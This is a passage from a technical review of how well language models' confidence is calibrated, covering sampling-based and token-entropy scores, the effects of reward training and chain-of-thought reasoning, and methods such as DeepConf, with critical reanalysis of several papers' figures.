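Size made no visible difference to the calibration of base models that answered directly. Even models with less than a billion parameters were well calibrated. They got fewer questions right, but their sampled answers also disagreed more, so their confidence was lower too. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, including the one by Kadavath and colleagues, had found that calibration improves with size, so this result may be specific to confidence measured by sampling open-ended answers.

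A chain of thought makes a base model underconfident because the method scores the most common answer. If 60% of the chains reach the correct answer to a problem and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, the most common answer is right but its confidence is only 60%. When nearly every problem is like this, accuracy is close to 100% at a confidence of 60%.

The same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so the mathematics itself doesn't explain the failure. According to the theory, calibration fails because the model can't predict its own answer. A model that needs a page of working to solve a problem usually can't predict at the outset which number it will reach.

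The researchers tested this condition directly on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a small add-on to each model to predict, straight after a GSM8K question, the distribution of final answers the model would go on to give. Models tended to be better calibrated where the add-on's prediction was closer to the model's actual distribution. The comparison pools direct answers with chains of thought, so some of the correlation may only reflect the difference between those two styles. The test is still useful because it predicts calibration without using any correct answers.

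### Why later training causes overconfidence

The calibration argument depends on the loss function. Instruction tuning on example responses uses the same loss as pretraining, but preference alignment and training with rewards do not. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated. A version trained further with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, was much worse calibrated. This result matches the theory, though it covers only one family of models.

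A small calculation shows why rewards for correct answers have this effect. Take a set of questions that a model cannot tell apart, where answer *a* is right 60% of the time and answer *b* is right 40% of the time. If the model gives *a* with probability $q$, its expected loss in pretraining is lowest at $q = 0.6$. Its expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Reward training therefore pushes the model to answer *a* every time. Its accuracy rises from 52% to 60%, but its confidence rises from 60% to 100%. So a model can become overconfident by learning exactly what the reward asks for, without acquiring a single false belief.

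Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, examined how this develops alongside token entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. Token entropy often falls very low in this kind of training, which is called entropy collapse. They varied the severity of the collapse by adding a term to the training objective that either encouraged or discouraged high entropy.

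Before training, correct responses had higher average log-probabilities per token than incorrect ones. Training raised the log-probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. Both effects were stronger when entropy collapsed more. They were largest when the added term pushed entropy down and smallest when it pushed entropy up most strongly.

The rise in log-probability is weak evidence of overconfidence about answers. On text sampled from a model, average surprisal equals average token entropy, so when one falls, the other must too. The narrowing gap is more informative because it suggests the scores became less useful for telling right responses from wrong ones. But the scores could still separate them just as well if they also became less spread out within each group.

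Better accuracy does not seem to require entropy collapse. In another run, Jin and colleagues encouraged higher entropy only when it fell below its level before training. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended above that of the ordinary run. Concentrating probability on answers the model already favored, as in the calculation above, therefore can't explain all of the gains.

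### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If rewards for correctness cause overconfidence, one remedy is to reward accurate confidence as well. The model states a confidence $p$ along with its answer, and the software subtracts the squared error used in the Brier score, $(p-c)^2$, with $c$ for the outcome (1 or 0). If the answer is right with probability $\mu$, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-c)^2\big] = (p-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu),$$

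which is lowest when $p = \mu$. The reward for correctness has to stay. Otherwise a model could earn a high score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that a reasoning model should state how confident it is that it can solve a problem before it starts reasoning, and how confident it is in its answer afterward. These correspond to Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) and P(True). During training, the model answers each question several times. Training compares the first estimate with the share of those answers that were right, and the second with whether the particular answer it refers to was right.

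By the formula above, the early number would have the same best value whether its target was a single answer or the group's share, so the main benefit of using the group's share there is less noise. The choice of target matters more for the late number, because training it toward the group's share would teach the model to assign the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question.

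On a set of mathematics problems, this method gave a 7-billion-parameter model an ECE 52.5% lower than the best method with a single confidence statement. It also had the best Brier score and AUROC, and its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of the best. In a 30-billion-parameter model, it had the best ECE but not the best Brier score or AUROC. It also had the best ECE and Brier score on GPQA and TriviaQA, which differ from the training problems. Finlay and colleagues used the same training protocol for all the methods, so the comparison is fairer than one between published figures, although they adapted the competing methods themselves.

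A different aim is to make a model's stated confidence match its own uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) calls this faithful calibration, and estimates the model's uncertainty from how well its sampled responses agree. A model can therefore be faithfully calibrated even when its answer is wrong.

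The method rewards faithfulness, correctness and ordinary calibration. It also has the model predict how faithful its confidence scores were in each response. When a response is more faithful than average, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of the training signal by a number between 1 and 2, which is higher the more accurate the prediction was. Training on a single dataset improved faithfulness across ten tasks and preserved accuracy. The largest gain over standard reinforcement learning was 63%.

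A faithful confidence report reproduces any errors in the model's underlying uncertainty. If preference training has made a model's samples agree too often, a faithful report of that agreement will be overconfident. This is a good reason to keep rewarding ordinary calibration as well, as Liu and colleagues do.

### How a model's own text raises its confidence

After a chain of thought, an answer's token probability mostly reflects how well the answer agrees with the reasoning. During generation, the prefix includes the model's own guesses, and the network processes them the same way it processed text from the training data during pretraining.

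Welch and colleagues tested how much of a model's final confidence comes from mentions of the answer in its own reasoning. They used chains of thought that Qwen3-VL-8B had written while answering questions about pictures. In each chain, they replaced every mention of the final answer with a mask symbol and recalculated that answer's probability. As a control, they masked an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. The table shows how well the answer's probability ranked correct answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random.

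| Text before the answer | OK-VQA (general knowledge) | MathVista (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full chain of thought | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Chain with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Chain with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

Hiding the answer restored almost all of the ranking quality that reasoning had removed on the general knowledge questions, but much less in mathematics. This is probably because a step such as "340 + 68 =" determines the answer without stating it, so most of the influence remains when the answer is hidden.

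Length alone doesn't explain the effect, because longer chains tended to have lower confidence. The rise in confidence also had little to do with correctness. On MathVista, the probability of the final answer grew at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. Some growth is inevitable because the researchers tracked the answer each chain ended with, but a useful signal would have grown more for correct answers.

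Repeated answering produces the same effect in an extreme form. Welch and colleagues had the model reason about and answer 200 MathVista questions, then repeat both steps several times in the same conversation. After a single round, the probability of the answer rose to almost 1 and stayed there, but accuracy did not improve. Five repeated answers in one conversation therefore provide hardly more evidence than one answer. Five separate runs would be more informative, since each could follow a different line of reasoning.

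Reasoning made agreement between separate runs better calibrated. Across four instruction-tuned models and four datasets, it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of this agreement in all 16 comparisons, but increased the ECE of the answer's token probability in 13.

The effect of chains of thought on calibration by agreement seems to depend on how well calibrated the model was before it reasoned. Nakkiran and colleagues found the clearest damage in base models, which were well calibrated when they answered directly. Welch and colleagues studied instruction-tuned models, whose direct answers agreed with each other far more often than they were right. Reasoning reduced this overconfidence, which post-training had probably caused.

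### Does calibration get worse as reasoning continues?

Two studies report that it does, but their numbers don't support that conclusion. In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solve 300 GSM8K problems step by step and turned the average token log-probability of each step into a confidence score. The score's expected calibration error (ECE) for the final answer was 0.186 at the first step and 0.312 at the eighth.

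This score cannot exceed 0.818, and at the first step all 300 problems scored between 0.802 and 0.818. The ECE of a nearly constant score is its distance from the accuracy, which was 63%, so the error at the first step is about 0.18. Only a few dozen solutions had an eighth step, and an ECE of 0.312 implies that about half of them were right. The ECE therefore rose because harder problems needed more steps, while the confidence score hardly changed. On the full set of 1,319 problems, the same model was right about 90% of the time, so the same nearly constant score would have looked underconfident.

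Zhao's other result is stronger. At every step, the software sampled five continuations and calculated the entropy of their final answers. Solutions in which this answer entropy never rose from one step to the next were right more often than the others, and each additional rise went with lower accuracy:

| Number of rises | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% | 63.7% |
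| 1 | 86.4% | 43.4% |
| 2 | 72.3% | 24.2% |
| 3 or more | 63.9% | 9.7% |

In the set of 300 problems, the drop in entropy from start to finish did not predict correctness. Zhao concludes that the shape of the entropy curve matters more than the size of the drop.

The shape of the entropy path may matter partly because it reflects how uncertain the model is. If the probability of one answer stays at 0.9, five samples will all agree at one step and disagree at the next about 24% of the time, which counts as a rise in entropy even though the probability hasn't changed. At a probability of 0.99, this happens about 5% of the time. Counting rises therefore tends to identify questions the model is unsure about. The pattern held after controlling for solution length and agreement among three separate solutions, but three samples measure uncertainty only roughly. Agreement among three full solutions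 was also slightly better for choosing which problems to answer. When each method answered 73.7% of the 300 problems, 70.6% of the answers chosen by agreement were correct, compared with 68.8% for the entropy path, which used nearly twice as many tokens.

In the second study, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) wrote 47 trick questions and asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer them with no, light, medium or heavy reasoning, then state its confidence. They report an expected calibration error of 0.044 without reasoning, 0.104 with light reasoning, 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy, and warn that a little reasoning may be worse than none.

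These ECE values cannot be right if they come from the same responses as the paper's other figures. Without reasoning, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.493. ECE averages the absolute differences between confidence and accuracy across bins, so it can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy. It should therefore have been at least 0.493 without reasoning and at least 0.245 with heavy reasoning.

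The accuracy and confidence figures, however, suggest that reasoning halved the model's overconfidence on these questions, mainly by making it right more often. Between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, while mean confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%. This result is uncertain because only 42% of all the responses in the study contained a usable answer and confidence score, and responses that express doubt may be harder to parse.

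Hiremath and Hiremath also offer a theoretical model in which the first hypothesis is fixed and every later token makes it look more convincing. Growing overconfidence follows from these assumptions, but the large gain in accuracy suggests the language model often replaced its first hypothesis.

### Confidence before and after answering

Most direct comparisons find that confidence measured before a model answers is less trustworthy than confidence measured afterward, even though the model's own text may inflate the later measurement. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models how likely they were to solve a problem, let them solve it, and then asked how likely their answer was to be right. The problems came from nine datasets of factual, logical and mathematical questions.

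Verbalized confidence was usually better when models stated it after answering rather than before, though most gains were modest. The clearest gain was for the two closed models in mathematics, where ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.21 and AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. For the open models in mathematics, AUROC rose only from 0.59 to 0.62. On logical questions, the closed models' confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers slightly better when stated before answering.

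The ECE values in this study are probably higher than users would encounter, because Kale selected questions so that between 35% and 65% of a model's answers in a dataset were right. A perfectly calibrated model that was right 95% of the time, and always gave 95% confidence, would appear 30 points overconfident on a selection where only 65% of its answers were right. AUROC is the safer figure here because it doesn't depend on the share of correct answers.

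*Beyond Calibration* (October 2026) reports a larger difference in mathematics, where the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence was 0.500 (chance) before answering and 0.791 afterward. The improvement was again small for factual recall. This makes sense because recalling a fact produces little working that could reveal a mistake.

A model can become more certain without its judgments becoming more accurate. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly asked Qwen2.5-7B whether it could solve a problem correctly, each time showing it more of its own solution. The probability of "yes" moved toward 1 for problems where its final reply was "yes" and toward 0 for the others. This shows that the model became more certain about whether it could solve each problem, but not whether it was right.

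These results fit together once we separate calibration from discrimination and specify how the confidence was read. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times and gets it right in 60 of them. Checking an answer afterward approves 54 of the 60 right answers and 8 of the 40 wrong ones. Three ways of reading its confidence would then give these results:

| Reading | Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
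|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before answering | 0.60 every time | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Token probability of the answer after reasoning | 0.99 every time | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Check after answering | 0.87 if approved, 0.16 if not | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.12 |

The confidence reading taken before the answer is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish between attempts, because they all start from the same question. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason its confidence estimates were worse before answering. Over many questions, an early reading can still do better than chance by separating easy problems from hard ones. The finished answer contains more information, which a good check uses. Token probability is also measured after the reasoning, but it mostly reflects whether the answer follows from the text before it.

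Welch and colleagues' results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista show the same split in real data. When the model reasoned first, the ranking score of the answer's token probability fell from 0.432 to 0.219. The score rose from 0.473 to 0.557 for a separate question about whether the answer was correct, and from 0.345 to 0.684 for agreement between ten runs. The separate question was not reliable on every task. Its score fell from 0.709 to 0.314 when the model named pet breeds from photographs, a task where reasoning slightly reduced accuracy.

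Confidence can be estimated much faster before the model answers than after. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, an estimate took 25 to 44 milliseconds before the answer and tens to hundreds of seconds after it. An early estimate can therefore help decide, before the model generates an answer, whether to search for information or send the question to a stronger model.

Kale tried to combine the two. For the five open models, a linear probe learned to predict correctness from activations recorded after the answer. A second predictor then learned to match that probe's confidence using only activations from before the answer. The table gives the AUROC of this distilled predictor and of ordinary probes trained on right and wrong answers:

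| Questions | Ordinary probe, before | Distilled predictor, before | Ordinary probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logical | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematical | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The distilled predictor has no access to what the model will write, so its advantage probably comes from better training targets. A graded confidence such as 0.7 is less noisy than a single right-or-wrong label. Kale reports that 25 training examples were enough for the distilled predictor to beat an ordinary early probe trained on the same number. That comparison favors the distilled predictor, because the probe that supplied its targets was trained on the full training set. The distilled predictor also worked on new datasets with the same type of question, but did much worse when moved to a different type, such as from factual recall to mathematics.

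## How well token-level scores predict correct answers

Token-level scores can rank short factual answers about as well as methods that sample many replies. They are less reliable for long chains of thought, where some scores mostly measure the chain's length. They also miss errors that the model makes with high confidence at every token.

### From token values to one score

A response has an entropy value for every token, and a monitor has to reduce these values to one score. Consider two invented replies to a question about the capital of Australia. In reply A, "I believe the capital would be Canberra", the model was unsure of the wording but not of the city. In reply B, "The capital city of Australia is Sydney", the wording was almost fixed but several cities were likely. Suppose each city's name takes two tokens. The entropies in bits are:

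| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (city) | 8 (city) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reply B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Six common rules give these scores:

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Which looks more certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.78 | 0.29 | B |
| Maximum | 1.2 | 1.5 | A |
| Highest average of any four tokens in a row | 1.0 | 0.48 | B |
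| Mean of the last three tokens | 0.43 | 0.53 | A |
| Mean of the answer tokens | 0.1 | 0.75 | A |
| First answer token | 0.1 | 1.5 | A |

Reply B has the lower mean entropy because six of its eight tokens are predictable wording. The maximum falls on the one doubtful choice. But in a chain of thought with thousands of tokens, the maximum may well fall on a word such as "Wait" that has no effect on the answer. The highest average over a sliding window is little affected by isolated spikes but rises over long uncertain stretches. When the score measures confidence instead of entropy, the equivalent is the lowest window average.

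### Short factual answers

The first answer token works well when the reply is a name or a date, because the model often chooses between answers at that token. *The First Token Knows* turns its entropy $H$ into a score between 0 and 1, using the $K = 100$ most probable tokens:

$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}.$$

The experiments covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each answering 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, another set of factual questions. The table gives the average AUROC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones:

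| Score | Generations per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First answer token | 1 | 0.820 |
| Agreement of ten samples, grouped by meaning | 11 | 0.793 |
| Agreement of ten samples, exact wording | 11 | 0.791 |
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.700 |

The first-token score was significantly better than agreement by meaning in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so it is safer to say that it performs about as well with a fraction of the computation. The two scores had an average correlation of 0.67, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021. Sampling may perform somewhat worse because ten samples allow only eleven possible scores, which leaves many ties.

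Longer answers tended to have lower first-token scores. On PopQA, this correlation nearly disappeared after controlling for whether the answer was right. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remained for two of the models.

Obeso and colleagues found a similar result on TriviaQA using a slightly different score, the highest token entropy within the answer. Its AUROC was 0.938 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.842 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.910 and 0.810 for semantic entropy.

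### Worked solutions in mathematics

When a model reasons before it answers, it assigns its answer tokens probabilities near 1 whether or not the answer is right. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) compared scores from the answer tokens with scores from the full response for five models on three sets of word problems (GSM8K, the harder GSMHard, and SVAMP). Qwen3-4B answered 93.8% of the GSM8K problems correctly, and its answer-token score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062, the same as a constant score of 1 would have had.

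The mean probability of all tokens in the response had a lower ECE than the answer-token scores in all 15 model-dataset combinations. Ma and colleagues conclude that small differences along the whole chain add up to useful information. In their plot of the running average of token probability for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the curves for right and wrong responses start together and then separate.

The ECE figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they again depend heavily on the model's accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean token probability had an ECE of 0.053 on GSM8K, where the model was right 82% of the time, and 0.457 on GSMHard, where it was right 35% of the time. If the score was too high throughout on GSMHard, it averaged about 0.81 there, close to the model's accuracy on GSM8K, so it hardly reflected how much harder the problems were.

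Mapping the scores to probabilities, using questions with known answers, can correct scores that are generally too high or too low, and 50 examples were often enough for a large improvement. But the mapping depends on how difficult those examples are. For Llama-3.1-8B's answer-token score, a mapping fitted on GSM8K reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on GSMHard by 0.209, while one fitted on GSMHard increased the ECE on GSM8K by 0.189.

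The study also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the distributions at the answer tokens change. It had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models. It requires about five extra passes through the network and a dropout rate tuned separately for each model and dataset.

*On Calibration of Modern Language Models* (2026), from the machine learning conference ICML, reports the same main findings. It probably describes the same study, because the two abstracts are very similar, so it should not count as independent support.

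### DeepConf: choosing among many chains

A common way to raise accuracy is to sample many chains of thought and take a majority vote on the answer. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepConf, which uses token confidence to decide which chains count in the vote. Token confidence, which Nagle and colleagues also used, is high when one token has most of the probability.

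DeepConf averages token confidence over sliding windows, typically of 2,048 tokens. A reasoning chain's score can be the confidence of its lowest window, the average of its lowest 10% of windows, or the average over its last 2,048 tokens. The first two are meant to catch a short stretch of failed reasoning that a mean over the whole chain can hide. In the strictest setting, DeepConf generates 512 chains, keeps the 10% with the highest scores, and weights their votes by confidence.

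These are some of the accuracies, in percent. HMMT is another mathematics competition.

| Model and test | Plain vote | Top 10% by lowest windows | Top 10% by last tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 87.5 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 79.5 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 72.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 98.1 | 99.9 |
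| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 90.5 | 88.9 |

Filtering chains by confidence in their last tokens raised accuracy by more than one percentage point in seven of the 14 combinations of model and test, and lowered it in three. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems on which the model is confidently wrong. Weighting the votes by mean confidence without discarding any chains changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so the gains come from the filtering.

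AIME and HMMT have 30 problems each, so a gain of five percentage points is only one or two problems. The researchers averaged each result over 64 runs, but every run used the same problems and drew its chains from the same pool, so the average does not show how well the method would work on new problems.

DeepConf can also stop chains early. It completes 16 chains and uses their lowest window scores to set a threshold. It then stops any later chain whose current window scores below the threshold, and ends sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. With the strict threshold, this saved 44% to 85% of the tokens on the four mathematics competitions, and accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +7.8 points. But the baseline always generated all 512 chains, so part of the saving comes from ending sampling once the chains agree, which an unweighted vote could also do.

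*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* compares the number of tokens that different methods need to reach the same accuracy. With GPT-OSS-20B, DeepConf's filters often needed more tokens than a plain vote (about eight times as many in one setting) and sometimes never reached the target accuracy. This is plausible because even when a filter keeps only one chain in ten, the model still has to generate the other nine.

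### Average entropy as a reason to stop

*Think Just Enough* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) uses mean token entropy to decide whether a model needs to reason further. The model writes a first attempt of up to 8,192 tokens. If the attempt's mean entropy is below the average for correct first attempts, the software stops there. Otherwise the model continues for three more rounds. Sharma and Chopra tested two GPT-OSS models and Qwen3-30B on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond.

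Correct first attempts had lower entropy on average than incorrect ones in all nine combinations. For Qwen3-30B on AIME 2024, for example, correct attempts averaged 0.244 bits and incorrect ones averaged 0.447. The gaps ranged from 0.66 to 1.95 standard deviations, which would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.68 to 0.92 if the entropies were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups.

The paper reports savings of 25% to 50% with almost no loss of accuracy, but the actual savings may be smaller. Every savings figure for AIME in the main results is a multiple of 1/30, such as 36.7% (11 out of 30). This suggests that the figures are the share of questions on which the model stopped early, and the model still used tokens on the first round of each of those questions. The paper also gives two different figures for Qwen3-30B on AIME 2024, 43.3% and 24%.

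The method failed on Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model without the same reasoning training. On GPQA-Diamond, its mean entropy was 0.242 bits for correct answers and 0.255 for incorrect ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Sharma and Chopra conclude that the entropy gap between correct and incorrect answers comes from advanced post-training.

The signal does seem weaker in this model, where the gap was only 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.72 to 0.82 for the other three models on the same questions. But the models differ in many ways besides their training, though Jin and colleagues found in experiments on a single model that training with rewards narrowed a similar gap. Obeso and colleagues' TriviaQA result above shows that token entropy can be useful in Llama 3.3 70B, so the failure may be specific to averaging entropy over long answers to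 hard science questions.

In *Explore Briefly, Then Decide*, Bin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tracked the running average of token entropy during generation. On GSM8K problems that the models solved, the average rose at first and then fell or leveled off in models that answer without long reasoning, but it kept rising to the end in Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode. In one example, it continued to rise after the correct answer appeared about a third of the way through. It also rose for wrong answers, but more steeply, so a monitor that triggers when the average falls might not trigger before the response ends.

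The researchers then trained Qwen3 models with cumulative entropy regulation, which gave correct answers more reward if the running average was low at the end and gave wrong answers nothing. On GSM8K, this reduced Qwen3-4B's average response from 1,349 to 391 tokens and raised accuracy from 92.8% to 94.1%. On AIME 2024, responses were 19% shorter, but accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.1%. Part of the effect came from the training itself, since rewarding correct answers regardless of the average reduced GSM8K responses to 887 tokens and gave the highest accuracy, 95.2%.

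### The chain-length audit

Models tend to write longer reasoning chains when a problem is hard for them, so shorter chains are more often right. A confidence score that falls as chains get longer could therefore seem to detect errors when it only tracks length. Mallappa tested this explanation for DeepConf's lowest-window score in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (October 2026).

Mallappa sampled 8,000 chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 16 for each of 200 problems from MATH-500 and 300 from GSM8K. The AUROC compares only right and wrong chains for the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot affect it. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a straight line predicting the score from the logarithm of chain length, then subtracted the predicted value from each score.

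| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest 2,048-token window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length alone predicted correct answers better than the confidence score did on MATH-500, and equally well on GSM8K. With length controlled for, the confidence score did no better than chance on either benchmark.

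#### Why the lowest window falls with length

The lowest window score in a long chain of thought is usually lower than in a short one, even if the average score is the same, because the longer chain has more chances for an extreme. Similarly, the coldest month in a fifty-year weather record is usually colder than the coldest in a five-year record, even if the climate has not changed. With windows of 2,048 tokens, a chain of 2,048 tokens has only one full window, so its lowest window score is its average. A chain of 8,192 tokens has room for four separate windows. If their scores vary independently around the same average, with a normal distribution, the lowest will be about one standard deviation below that average.

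How much this matters depends on how much the windows vary. Token confidence tends to stay somewhat high or low for long stretches, and a moving average over 2,048 tokens keeps most of that slow variation. If each token's confidence were independent of its neighbors', averaging would shrink the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{2048} \approx 45$, and even the lowest window would be close to the mean.

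Mallappa confirmed this within single chains. When the examined part of a MATH-500 chain grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the confidence of its lowest window fell by 0.74. Shuffling the tokens' confidence values, which removes their slow drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. The fall was 1.10 in artificial signals that had the same drift but were otherwise random. The drift is therefore enough to explain the fall without any breakdown in the reasoning.

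Most GSM8K chains were shorter than one window, so their score was their mean confidence. Longer GSM8K chains had lower mean confidence.

#### Dips at "Wait"

Confidence falls sharply when a model writes a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". On MATH-500, it dropped to about 1.3 standard deviations below the reasoning chain's average and took around 50 tokens to recover. The dip had the same shape whether the chain's final answer was right or wrong, so a single dip doesn't help predict correctness. Chains with wrong answers contained slightly more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens compared with 5.8 in chains with right answers.

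Confidence also fluctuated more rapidly from one token to the next in wrong chains. This was one of the few signals that length did not fully explain, but its AUROC was only about 0.55 after removing the effect of length, and combining it with length did not improve the ranking over length alone.

#### What the audit means for DeepConf

None of the confidence scores consistently improved the majority vote. Sampling fewer chains did at least as well as using the scores to stop early. With half the full compute on MATH-500, sampling fewer chains reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for the best confidence-based rule. On GSM8K, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

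However, even a perfect filter could have raised voting accuracy on MATH-500 by only half a percentage point, because the plain vote was right on 92.0% of the problems and only 92.5% had a correct answer among their 16 chains. The AUROC on MATH-500 is also based on only 31 problems that had both right and wrong chains.

The audit covers one small model and two benchmarks, with chains of at most 8,192 tokens. DeepConf's reported gains come from models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on harder problems, where the link between length and correctness may differ. DeepConf's main experiments compare it only with single chains and plain votes, so it is still unclear how much of those gains a vote among the shortest chains would match.

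### Confident errors

Token scores and sampling cannot reveal some errors. For example, a model may name Sydney as Australia's capital in nearly every sample. No calculation on the model's probabilities can distinguish this error from an equally confident correct answer.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, measured how often a model gives the same wrong answer across repeated samples. They sampled ten or more responses per question on seven datasets and grouped them by meaning. Among questions that the model answered incorrectly, the share for which all responses fell into one group, making semantic entropy zero, ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of financial texts.

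The 99% figure probably overstates how often the model repeated the same error. The researchers grouped responses by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two long summaries that differ in one number would have very similar embeddings, so they could end up in the same group even if only one was wrong.

When all responses were in one group, median token uncertainty was higher for false answers than for correct ones on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the false answers had lower token uncertainty than the median correct answer. A score unrelated to correctness would give about 50%, so token uncertainty did not help distinguish false answers from correct ones on the worst dataset.

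### Combining the two kinds of signal

Since sampling and token probabilities can miss different errors, Pawar and colleagues tested several ways to combine them:

- **Gated** uses semantic entropy if the responses disagree. If they all agree, it uses a classifier trained on token probabilities.
- **Stacked** gives both kinds of signal to one classifier for every question.
- **CoCoA**, an earlier method, multiplies the token-level uncertainty of one response by its average difference in meaning from the others. It needs no training.

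For comparison, a score called TopK uses only token probabilities. It adds the mean token entropy over all samples to the variance of the samples' average log-probabilities.

Across 26 combinations of model and dataset, Stacked had the best AUROC or tied for it in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five and Gated in three. A method based on meaning alone came first only once. Stacked was within 0.05 of the best method in 20 combinations, but this count favors Stacked because the researchers tried three versions of it and only one of TopK. On every dataset, the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one competitor's.

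Even the best methods left many errors undetected. With GPT-5.4, the highest AUROC on each dataset was between 0.67 and 0.81. The service returned only one candidate token per position for this model, so TopK's entropy term was always zero and its score depended only on the variance between samples. In a separate test on finance and law questions, using three candidates instead of one raised TopK's AUROC from 0.621 to 0.721.

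Response length also mattered on SQuAD, a test in which the model finds a short answer in a passage. It was the strongest feature for separating false answers from correct ones, though this may reflect the test's format more than false answers in general.

### Invented details in long text

Token entropy is much less useful for finding invented names, dates and citations in long replies. Obeso and colleagues compared it with their linear probes. They scored each detail by its highest-scoring token, except on MATH, where they scored the whole solution. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

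| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual replies) | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| HealthBench (long medical replies) | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 |

The gap between short and long replies may arise because a model has more valid ways to continue a long text. A question about a capital has one correct answer, so uncertainty over the city suggests an error. A long reply about a legal topic could mention any of several real court cases, so entropy can be high just before the name of a real case.

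On LongFact, when each method's threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 10% of the real details, token entropy flags 30% of the invented ones and the probe flags 65%. In a set of replies with 800 real details and 200 invented ones, each method would wrongly flag 80 real details, while token entropy would flag about 61 of the invented ones and the probe about 129.

Unlike token entropy, the probe needs expensive labels, but these can be reused to some extent. In tests of a more elaborate probe, which also slightly adjusts the model's weights, probes trained on one model usually came within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of their normal performance when applied to another model's text.

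## The risk of fixing in advance which signals to monitor

Before a monitor runs, its designers have to choose a signal, a threshold, and a point in the response at which to read the signal. For example, they might flag any response whose answer tokens have a mean entropy above 0.5 bits. That rule assumes the model's uncertainty shows in the answer tokens and not in the reasoning before them. It also assumes 0.5 bits means the same thing for every prompt and every version of the model.

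A fixed choice like this can fail in four ways:

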